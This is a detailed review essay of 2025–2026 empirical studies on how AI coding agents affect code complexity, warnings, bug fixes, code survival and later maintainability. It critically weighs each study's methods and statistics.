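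The increases that He and colleagues observed are far smaller. A 41.6 percent rise in complexity would reduce later output by about 22 percent. Even that is probably too high, because this model also holds codebase size fixed, so the reduction comes only from complexity beyond what size would predict. The 9 percent rise that size doesn't explain would reduce output by about 6 percent. Complexity therefore can't be the main reason the extra output disappeared within two months.

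He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Consistent with this, projects still added more lines than predicted in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration. This is weak evidence, though, because people are more likely to edit any file in a busy month. Lines added is also a poor measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

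### Projects that let agents open pull requests

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dates adoption by a project's first agent-written pull request. This is more direct evidence than a configuration file, which shows only that someone prepared to use an agent. The study covers a wide range of agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin, and includes only projects with at least ten agent pull requests. Most of the projects adopted agents in mid-2025, and the data run to November 2025.

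The researchers split the adopters by earlier use of an AI-enabled code editor (an IDE, or integrated development environment, such as Cursor). They found no trace of one in 401 "agent-first" projects, while 117 "IDE-first" projects had used one before their first agent pull request. After adopting agents, agent-first projects had 36 percent more commits and 77 percent more lines added per month, while IDE-first projects showed no significant change in either. Total cognitive complexity rose by 35 percent in agent-first projects and 43 percent in IDE-first ones. Warnings rose by 18 and 19 percent, but the IDE-first increase was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives increases of 18 percent for warnings and 39 percent for complexity "across settings", which are about midway between the figures for the two groups.

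The IDE-first result looks more troubling because complexity rose without a lasting gain in output. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents may add complexity to such projects without making them faster. But complexity in this group was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the cause was probably something other than the agent, possibly the earlier AI editor. The group also had only 73 controls. The agent-first result is more reliable. In that group, complexity rose gradually, from 21 percent above the prediction in the month of adoption to about 49 percent above it five months later. Output stayed high over the same period, so growth could again explain much of the increase.

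He, Agarwal and Vasilescu worked on both the Cursor study and this one, using the same estimator and the same SonarQube software to score code. An error in that procedure would affect both results, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were separate. Xu and colleagues, a different team, reported smaller estimates.

### Projects that give agents written rules

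Teams might be able to limit any complexity that agents add by telling the agents how to write code. In a rules file, for example, they might instruct an agent to use named constants or to run a style checker before finishing. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects from the pull-request study according to whether they had committed any such configuration by November 2025. The main comparison is between the 214 agent-first projects without configuration and the 182 with it. All figures below are percentage changes after adoption, and those in brackets are not statistically significant.

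| Outcome | All agent-first (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent-first, no configuration | Agent-first, with configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cognitive complexity | +34.9 | +52.7 | +26.7 |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7 | +24.1 | +14.0 |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.9) | +15.4 | +14.2 |
| Commits per month | +36.3 | +37.6 | +27.5 |
| Lines added per month | +76.6 | +48.1 | +68.7 |

In the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, complexity rose by 27 percent in configured projects, about half as much as in projects with no configuration, even though the configured projects added more lines. That increase doesn't support their conclusion that the loss of quality falls "almost entirely" on projects with no configuration.

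The gap between the groups is also uncertain. On the log scale, the effects on complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.187 has a standard error of about 0.141, so it is well short of statistical significance. The groups share their controls, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller. Agents' effect on duplicated lines is unclear too. Both groups show a larger rise than the 7.9 percent for agent-first projects as a whole, although an overall effect would normally lie between those of its parts.

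Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating", mainly because of confounding. Configured projects were more popular, with a median of 174 stars against 55, and teams that write rules for agents may also review code more strictly, test more or pay for better models. Timing is another problem, because only 3.8 percent of the configured agent-first projects had committed their first rules before the month of the first agent pull request. Some teams may have written rules because quality was slipping, which would make the benefit of rules look too small. But projects that are going well may also be more likely to survive long enough to get rules, which would make the benefit look too large. A trial that assigned rules to projects at random would give much stronger evidence. In the meantime, writing a rules file takes so little effort that it is worth trying on weak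 evidence.

### Which projects the studies miss

Configuration files are an imperfect way to identify projects that use agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified 509 projects with at least ten agent pull requests each, and 236 of them had no committed configuration. A search for configuration files would miss these projects, where complexity seems to have risen most. In the other projects, the files may have been added after agent use began, so some months counted as "before" could include agent-written code. Both problems would make the estimated effect too small.

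Projects with configuration files are also more often about AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of these files, found that 27.9 percent of adopters were projects about language models, generative AI or agents, compared with 13.3 percent of matched projects without the files. Adjusting for age and activity weakened the association but did not eliminate it. AI software changed very quickly in 2024 and 2025, and its developers may have had more reason than others to add features quickly. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between AI projects and other projects, but not a difference in how fast the two groups were growing.

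A project's first agent pull request is an unreliable marker of adoption because little further use often follows. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports a median of only one or two agent pull requests per project over three months. Agarwal and colleagues ensure real use by requiring at least ten. But a project can reach ten only by staying active after adoption, and the controls did not have to meet an equivalent requirement. This difference probably exaggerates the growth in output, and with it the growth in total complexity.

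Many of the control projects also use AI. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of agent use by February 2026. The rate was lower during the Cursor study, but many developers already had completion tools and chatbots. The estimated effects therefore compare agents with ordinary practice at the time, not with code written entirely by hand. In the Cursor study, the effects were somewhat larger in projects without signs of other AI tools, which would be expected if other AI use was hiding part of the difference.

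Most of the projects were also small. The median adopter in the Cursor study had three contributors and 50 stars. Volunteers can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, and many small projects have nobody whose job is to review code. Companies may catch more problems, or they may keep using an agent longer and accumulate more. Difference-in-differences studies inside firms offer indirect evidence, because they measure delivery speed and stability rather than complexity.

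Before-and-after comparisons almost necessarily leave out projects that used AI from the start, because these have no "before". This excludes a lot of software. Two-thirds of the adopters that Xu and colleagues found had too little history for their main analysis. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that agent adoption was more than twice as high in newly created projects as in the team's earlier sample, so the codebases that owe most to agents are the hardest to study this way. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dated AI use from saved chat logs, which are better evidence than a configuration file. In 632 of its 1,240 projects, the first chat took place before or just as the project appeared on GitHub. Among the other 608, the study found no broad decline in signs of quality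 such as tests, build checks and the share of commits that fix bugs. It had no control group and did not measure complexity, so this is only mild evidence against a large hidden harm.

Both studies cover short periods for a question about the long run. The Cursor study averages less than six months of data per project after adoption, and the pull-request study's follow-up ends at six months. Teams may clean up the extra complexity later, or it may compound.

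The Cursor data end in August 2025 and the pull-request data in November 2025. Models have changed a great deal since then, and neither dataset covers the agents in use in December 2026. He et al. found slightly weaker effects on warnings and complexity among projects that adopted Cursor after it introduced its agent mode. This may be because better models were writing simpler code, but later adopters may also have been different kinds of projects, and most early adopters probably switched to agent mode during the study.

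## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Several research teams have followed individual flaws, lines and files through later commits, because project-wide figures, such as the rise in warnings after teams adopt agents, don't show who introduced a particular flaw or how long it stayed. Most found that agent-written code lasts about as long as human code, or somewhat longer, before anyone changes it. They disagree about whether it needs more bug fixes.

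### Tracing a flaw to a commit

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It identifies the commits from metadata, such as a bot's account name or a "Co-authored-by" line that names the assistant. This method misses code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot, and it doesn't show how much of a labelled commit a person wrote.

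For each commit, they used static analysis to find the warnings it introduced and then looked for those warnings in the current code:

1. Check each changed file as it stood just before the commit, and again just after.
2. Match the warnings that appear in both versions, allowing for lines that have shifted.
3. Attribute a new warning to the commit if it is on a line that the commit changed.
4. Check the latest version of the file for the same warning with similar code around it.

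Suppose a file has an unused variable on line 40, and an agent inserts ten lines above it, including one that catches every error and ignores it. The unused variable moves to line 50, but its warning matches the earlier one, so only the error-catching line counts against the agent.

Only 9.1 percent of the commits introduced warnings, but those commits introduced 484,366 in total, or about 17 each. Code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables and overly broad error handling, made up 89.3 percent of the warnings. Another 6.0 percent were correctness problems, mostly references to undefined variables, and 4.7 percent concerned security. Liu and colleagues checked 99 warnings by hand and found that about 14 percent were false alarms.

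| Assistant | Commits | Share that introduced a warning | Warnings per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |

Gemini has the highest share of commits with a warning, and Claude has the most warnings per commit. Neither measure adjusts for commit size or task difficulty, so the table is weak evidence about which assistant writes better code.

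The assistants also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they fixed. Liu and colleagues counted a new warning only if it was on a changed line, but counted a warning that disappeared as fixed wherever it was, which favours the assistants. They also left out commits that only delete code, which works against the assistants because these commits can remove warnings but rarely add them.

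### How many of the flaws remain

Of the 464,900 warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for warnings less than three months old (21.3 percent) and those more than nine months old (22.8 percent). If developers removed warnings at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Most removals therefore probably happen early, and warnings that remain after the first few months tend to stay. This inference is tentative because the older warnings came from earlier models and partly from different projects.

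The true survival rate may be higher than 22.7 percent. A warning counts as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, even for unrelated reasons. The commits also came from all branches (parallel versions of a codebase), so some may never have reached the main version, and their warnings would count as resolved too. For the hand-checked sample, the accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report imply that 48 of the 99 warnings had survived, about twice the overall rate. The sample may be unrepresentative, but a few huge commits whose warnings all disappeared together may also be pulling the overall rate down.

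Even an exact survival rate would be little evidence about agents without a comparison to human-written code, since people also leave warnings in their own code for years. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written software lasted a long time before removal. They left out a human baseline because commits with no trace of AI may still contain AI-written code. Such commits are a real problem, but they would mostly make the two groups look more alike, so an imperfect baseline would still have been useful.

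Two studies disagree on whether agents introduce security flaws more often than people do. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line as people in the same repositories, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found a suspicious security pattern in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Xia and Miller's result deserves somewhat more weight because they used a dedicated security scanner, while Kraishan searched for risky-looking text.

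### How soon someone changes the code

Another way to measure maintenance is to follow each line until someone changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers use survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The result is usually a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that, at any given time, an agent's surviving lines are changed or deleted at 1.5 times the rate of people's surviving lines.

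*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. By then, developers or agents had changed 28.0 percent of agents' lines and 34.5 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, agents' lines lasted longer (hazard ratio 0.83). Agents' and people's lines did not differ in the first two weeks, the period GitClear uses to measure churn.

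These figures weight every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant, because a few very large pull requests dominate the result. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting affects about 91 percent of the lines but only 1 percent of the pull requests.

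To test how much such choices matter, the same team ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), half on Devin and half on Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined. For those four, agents' lines lasted longer than people's in 42 of the 44 estimates, and 24 of the 44 were statistically significant. Copilot accounted for most of the effect. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Comparisons within repositories found no difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and people's, so these comparisons could have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

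Xia and Miller studied 182 repositories with sustained agent use, from May 2025 to May 2026. They found a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which is compatible with agents' lines lasting for a somewhat longer or noticeably shorter time. The ratio varied widely between projects.

Studies of units larger than lines also give little sign that agents' code is short-lived. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. Agents' files received about half as many commits as people's files in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, agents' files averaged 3.0 later commits and people's files averaged 3.3.

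Kraishan counted reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after merging. The rate was 11.5 percent for people's pull requests, 6.1 percent for Codex's and 14.5 percent for Devin's, with the other three agents close to people. These rates are rough because Kraishan counted revert-style commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and some of those may have undone other work. The human pull requests also came from a narrower set of repositories than the agents' did. Kraishan also concludes that no agent creates more follow-up work than people do, measured as later commits per line changed in the pull request. But this measure makes Claude Code look better because its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

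Code may change rarely because it is sound, because it is unused, or because developers find it hard to understand and avoid it. Sawada and colleagues warn about the last two possibilities, and commit histories can't rule them out because they don't record whether anyone runs the code. Files also differ in how often they change. Test files change less often than other code, for example, and files that have changed a lot recently tend to keep changing. When *Will It Survive?* adjusted for such differences, the hazard ratio moved from 0.83 to 0.88, so they explain only part of the gap.

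### Whether agent-written code needs more bug fixes

The reason for a change is better evidence of code quality than its timing, because developers also change sound code to add features. Xia and Miller sorted later commits by purpose and found that the rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 49 percent higher for lines written by agents than for lines written by people. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's.

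*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports a similar result. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5 percent needed a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. That ratio implies that about 2.8 percent of comparable human pull requests would need a fix, which is one or two fewer per hundred pull requests.

Sawada and colleagues, by contrast, found that bug fixes made up a smaller share of later commits to agents' files than to humans' files. New features made up a larger share, at 21.8 percent against 15.1 percent. In Rahman and colleagues' re-analysis, the share of bug fixes was about the same for both.

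| Study | Measure of bug-fixing | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 4.5% | about 2.8% (implied) |
| Sawada and colleagues | Share of later commits that fix bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Share of later commits that fix bugs, corrected for labelling errors | about 24% | about 24% |

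The studies disagree partly because it is hard to tell what a commit was for. A commit labelled "fix" may only tidy the formatting. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was statistically significant. The language models' labels matched human labels far better than the keyword-based ones did, and gave a ratio close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Xia and Miller's labels also matched a person's almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits, so poor labelling probably doesn't explain their finding.

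The studies also measure different things. If agents' code is changed more often for every reason, it can need more bug fixes even though fixes make up the same share of changes. This doesn't explain Sawada and colleagues' result, because agents' files also had fewer fixes in total, 181 against 284. But the study counted every fix to a file, including fixes to lines that people added later, and it left out Codex because its commits were hard to identify.

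Agents' code probably needs somewhat more bug fixes than people's code, but the evidence is not strong. The confidence intervals in the two studies that found an increase start at 5 and 10 percent, so the true increase could be small. Agents and people also work on different tasks. Agents may get well-specified tasks that rarely go wrong, which would hide problems with their code, or risky experiments, which would exaggerate them.

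In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to remove this difference by having agents solve issues that people resolved before 2021 and comparing the two sets of code. They have published only the study design so far, so the paper has no results to support its title.

Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When the share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8 percent higher. The increase was similar for commits people made without agents, which suggests that agent-written code creates work for human developers. But their model partly compares different projects, and projects that rely heavily on agents may have more bugs for other reasons.

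### Who does the later work

In Sawada and colleagues' data, people made 83 percent of the later commits to files created by agents, compared with 93 percent for files created by people. Rahman and colleagues' re-analysis gives similar figures, 88 and 97 percent. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. Devin usually changed its own code again within days, often to continue the same task, while Copilot typically did so after about six weeks.

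Xia and Miller found much more maintenance by agents, whose own commits accounted for nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. Xia and Miller counted lines, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because agents made less than 10 percent of such changes when Rahman and colleagues counted lines over their full period. More likely reasons are that Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained agent use and that their data run to May 2026 rather than the end of 2025 or January 2026.

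All of these figures probably overstate the human share. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name, so they counted agent-written code as human work when a developer committed it under their own name. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that list an agent as co-author, the human share fell from 88 to 84 percent, but many developers don't list the agent.

### Projects that merge code without review

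Xia and Miller tried to explain why agents' code fares so differently across projects. They defined a project's agentic maintenance burden as the hazard ratio for agents' lines compared with people's in that project. A burden of 1.2 means agents' lines are changed or removed at a 20 percent higher rate. The measure counts changes for any reason, including new features, so a high burden doesn't necessarily mean more bugs.

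The study then compared the burden across 177 projects using six characteristics, including technical debt, the number of contributors and the no-review rate (the share of merged pull requests that nobody reviewed). Only the no-review rate had a statistically significant effect. The predicted burden is 1.75 times as high for a project that reviews no merged pull requests as for one that reviews them all. A 10-percentage-point rise in the no-review rate therefore increases the predicted burden by about 6 percent (1.75^0.1 ≈ 1.06), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to about 12 percent.

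This evidence is suggestive at best. The six characteristics together explain only 6 percent of the variation between projects, and Xia and Miller chose them after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. They interpret the results as a sign that weak safeguards, including limited testing, raise the burden. But in their table, projects that changed test files more had a higher burden, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Teams that skip review may also use agents for prototypes they expect to rewrite, in which case more review would not reduce the burden by much.

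## Whether agent-written code is harder to change

Commit histories show which changes people and agents made, but not how hard each change was. Researchers can test whether agent-written code is harder to change by comparing two versions of the same program, one extended by a person without AI and the other by an agent or a person with AI help. They assign the same next task on both versions and measure how often or how quickly it is completed.

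The task, the tests and the kind of maintainer stay the same, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the inherited code. This design avoids a problem with the bug-fix figures, where agents and people work on different tasks. It also picks up problems that complexity metrics miss, such as a misleading function name or a wrong assumption about the input. But researchers can usually test only one or two later changes to a small program, while technical debt may take years to build up.

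In the experiments so far, people took no longer to extend code written with AI help than code written without it. Agents did worse on code written by agents, mostly because that code already had bugs.

### People extending code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. They worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that the researchers had deliberately made a bit untidy. In the first phase, participants added a way to filter recipes by total preparation and cooking time. This produced 39 solutions written with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 written without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to add a filter by cost per serving without using AI.

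| Second-phase result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis tools, and it falls as code smells accumulate. Test coverage is the share of lines that the test suite runs. None of the differences is statistically significant.

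The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75. That gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one, so they treat the result as evidence only against large effects. The timings were also rough, because about half the participants took breaks and many of them had to estimate their working time afterwards.

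Dropouts could also have biased the results. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution. Many probably never started, but if some gave up because the inherited code was too confusing, the results leave out the cases where the code was hardest to change.

The study randomly assigned the code people inherited, but not who used AI to write it. Participants in the first phase mostly worked the way they preferred, and the AI users included more Java beginners. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill in a second analysis, of code by habitual AI users. They estimated that others extended this code about 13 percent faster, with a range from 46 percent faster to 33 percent slower. The estimate depended heavily on their starting assumptions. When they started by assuming that AI use was harmful, the probability that it had helped the next developer fell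 from 76 percent to below 40 percent.

CodeHealth was not very sensitive here because it averages over the whole application, and one new filter touches only a few files. The individual code smells differed more, but not all in one direction. Among people who inherited AI-assisted code, 55 percent made an already complex method worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. They were also more likely to add a long compound condition (18 against 3 percent), but they more often removed a complex method altogether (20 against 9 percent).

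The median first-phase solution added 123 lines with AI and 166 without. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest solution added 10,788 lines, about 90 percent of them comments, tests and a styling library. Borg, who works for CodeScene, and the other researchers warn that careless use of AI could bloat codebases even if each file is easy to read.

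The trial's data are from October 2024 to January 2025. Some participants let an assistant write large parts of the solution, but the researchers did not see anyone hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about code that agents write largely by themselves.

### Agents building on human and agent code

Patel and colleagues tested agents in both roles, as the authors of the inherited code and as its maintainers. Their framework, CodeThread, starts from existing benchmarks, in which each task consists of a real issue from an open-source project, the code as it stood at the time, and tests for the fix. They turned each task into a chain of two pull requests:

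1. Delete the bodies of the functions that the issue concerns, leaving their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent write those functions again from a description of what they should do.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and has not already fixed the issue.
4. Have the same model fix the issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human code.

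They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, running each model once per task from each starting point. The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate changed when the model built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks that all four models could attempt. The task counts and the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
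|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by 1 to 13 points. The smaller benchmarks add little evidence, since each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to a single task. The average fall across all tasks and models is about 5.5 points, but it varies a lot by model. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, describes the drop as consistent, but GPT-5 solved exactly as many of the shared tasks on agent code as on human code. The average fall was larger for refactoring tasks (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

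To find out why, Patel and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. Static metrics of the inherited code did not explain these outcomes. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and length had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

A better predictor was whether the agent's functions checked their inputs or handled errors differently from the human-written ones. Where they did, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). In one case, whenever no error had occurred, the human code stored the time of the latest "heartbeat", a signal that a program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it. The existing tests didn't check this, so the mistake went unnoticed until the next task depended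 on it.

Such differences explain only some of the failures. Only the human version led to success in 292 cases, and only the agent version did in 162. A language model examined 262 of the 292 cases and traced the failing test to such a difference in 54 of them, or 21 percent. But many of the other failures may be due to chance, because each model had only one attempt. If chance alone would produce about 162 cases in each direction, the inherited code has to account for only the other 130, and the 54 traced cases would be about two-fifths of those.

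### Agents building on their own changes

In CodeThread, agents rewrote existing functions, which is an unusual task. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of real changes instead. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 open-source Python projects. Each episode is three changes in their historical order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. Most of the changes are small, with a median of 17 changed lines.

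An agent made all three changes in a row, each in a fresh session, so only the code carried over. For the second and third changes, the researchers also ran the same agent on the same task starting from the developers' own code. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier work (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). Their success rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. Chance is not a good explanation, because on the first change of each episode, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3 percent more tokens (the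 chunks of text a model reads and writes) on its own code. Starting from their own code therefore hurt agents mostly by making them fail more tasks, not by adding work to the tasks they solved.

Under a stricter definition of success, which also requires passing the tests for all earlier changes, the rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent, a gap of 14.0 points. This larger gap partly reflects faults that were already in the code, since in 68 percent of the pairs the agent's starting code failed tests for an earlier change. To succeed in those pairs, the agent also had to repair the existing fault without being told about it or seeing the tests, which it did only 1.9 percent of the time.

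Many of these faults were also unfinished work left over from earlier tasks, rather than regressions in the usual sense. The earlier tests check what the agent was supposed to add or fix in previous tasks, and on average the systems completed only about 43 percent of the first tasks. In 28 percent of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A person would often have noticed that the work was unfinished before merging it.

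### Broken behaviour and messy structure

Inherited code can hinder the next task because it is already wrong, or because it is correct but hard to change. Engineers usually use "technical debt" to mean the second problem, but an experiment that measures only whether the next task succeeds captures the effects of both. For example, suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery on orders under $50.

```
# Clean: the checkout and the invoice both use this rule
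def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

# Broken: an order of exactly $50 pays for delivery
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

# Messy: correct, but the rule is written twice
def checkout_total(total):
    return total + (0 if total >= 50 else 5)

def invoice_total(total):
    return total + (0 if total >= 50 else 5)
```

Suppose the next task is to give members free delivery from $30. An agent that starts from the broken version is likely to keep the ">" and replace 50 with a limit that depends on membership. A member who spends exactly $30 then pays for delivery, so the new task fails for the same reason as the old one. An agent that starts from the messy version may update the checkout and overlook the invoice, which then shows the wrong total. A test with an order of exactly $50 would have caught the faulty ">", but no test of the original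 behaviour would have caught the duplication, because the duplicated code still behaved correctly.

Pan and colleagues separated the two problems by checking whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when agents started from their own code instead of the developers'. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

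| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | (−1.4) | (+2.3) |
| Passes, and next task not already done | 619 | (−1.1) | (+2.7) |

About nine-tenths of the 5.6-point gap comes from tasks where the starting code already failed tests. One real case resembles the broken delivery rule. An agent working on a library that reads lists of code changes had to add a function that accepts text. Its function dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent copied its faulty logic into another function and failed again. It solved that second task when it started from the developers' code.

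Where the starting code passed its tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt lies mainly in failing tests and not in code that is harder to maintain. That is probably right for short sequences like these, but it is less certain than they suggest. Under the stricter definition, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so a disadvantage of more than half a point on agent-written code is unlikely. For the new task alone, it runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a disadvantage of a few points is still possible. The tasks in this group were also easier, with agents solving 54 percent of them from the developers' code under the stricter definition, compared with 24 percent in the group with failing tests. Code that fails its tests may also be badly structured, and some of the 7.6-point disadvantage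 in that group would then come from structure.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the effect of structure more directly in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, by making six pairs of codebases that behave the same but differ in tidiness. They used agents to make three clean codebases messier, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, and to tidy three messy ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. Most tasks involved the parts of the code where the two versions differed most.

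Tidiness made no difference to how often the agent succeeded, but on the cleaner versions the agent used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. This suggests that messy structure makes agents slightly less efficient but no less likely to succeed. The two researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define tidiness. The savings support their employer's interest, although the null result on success goes against it. The tidied-up pairs were also a weak test of complexity. In one of them, cognitive complexity per thousand lines was 103 in the cleaner version and 108 in the messier one. The pairs in which agents had made the code messier differed more, with scores of 34 and 217 in one case.

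The way an agent structures code can still make later code fail. In another case from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to update a library that reads schedules for automated jobs, because newer versions of Python had dropped a name that the code used. The developers' own fix defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the calls that the task involved. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the shared definition, so it crashed on the agent's version, and 8 of 10 tests failed. This is partly a product of the experiment, because the developers had written the later code for their own version. In a live project, they would have noticed the missing definition as soon as they ran the new code.

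There is little evidence on which structural features make code harder to change. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agents' passing code, including size and cognitive complexity, with later results. None predicted which changes would hinder the next task, but there were only 36 such cases. Simpler code was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only when it started from its own version.

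### Why the human trial and the agent experiments differ

The table below sets the results side by side.

| Experiment | Who made the next change | Inherited code had to pass tests | Result on AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | People without AI | Yes | 37 minutes faster (not significant) |
| Patel and colleagues | Agents | Yes | About 5.5 points fewer tasks solved |
| Pan and colleagues, all pairs | Agents | No | 5.6 points fewer new tasks solved |
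| Pan and colleagues, passing code only | Agents | Yes | 1.1 points fewer new tasks solved (not significant) |

Much of the apparent conflict between the human and agent results comes from supervision. In the human trial, a developer had reviewed the AI's suggestions, and the researchers passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests, so most broken code never reached the second developer. The closest agent comparison is the passing code in SWE-Maintain, which also shows no clear difference. The full SWE-Maintain results are closer to what would happen in a project that merges whatever an agent produces.

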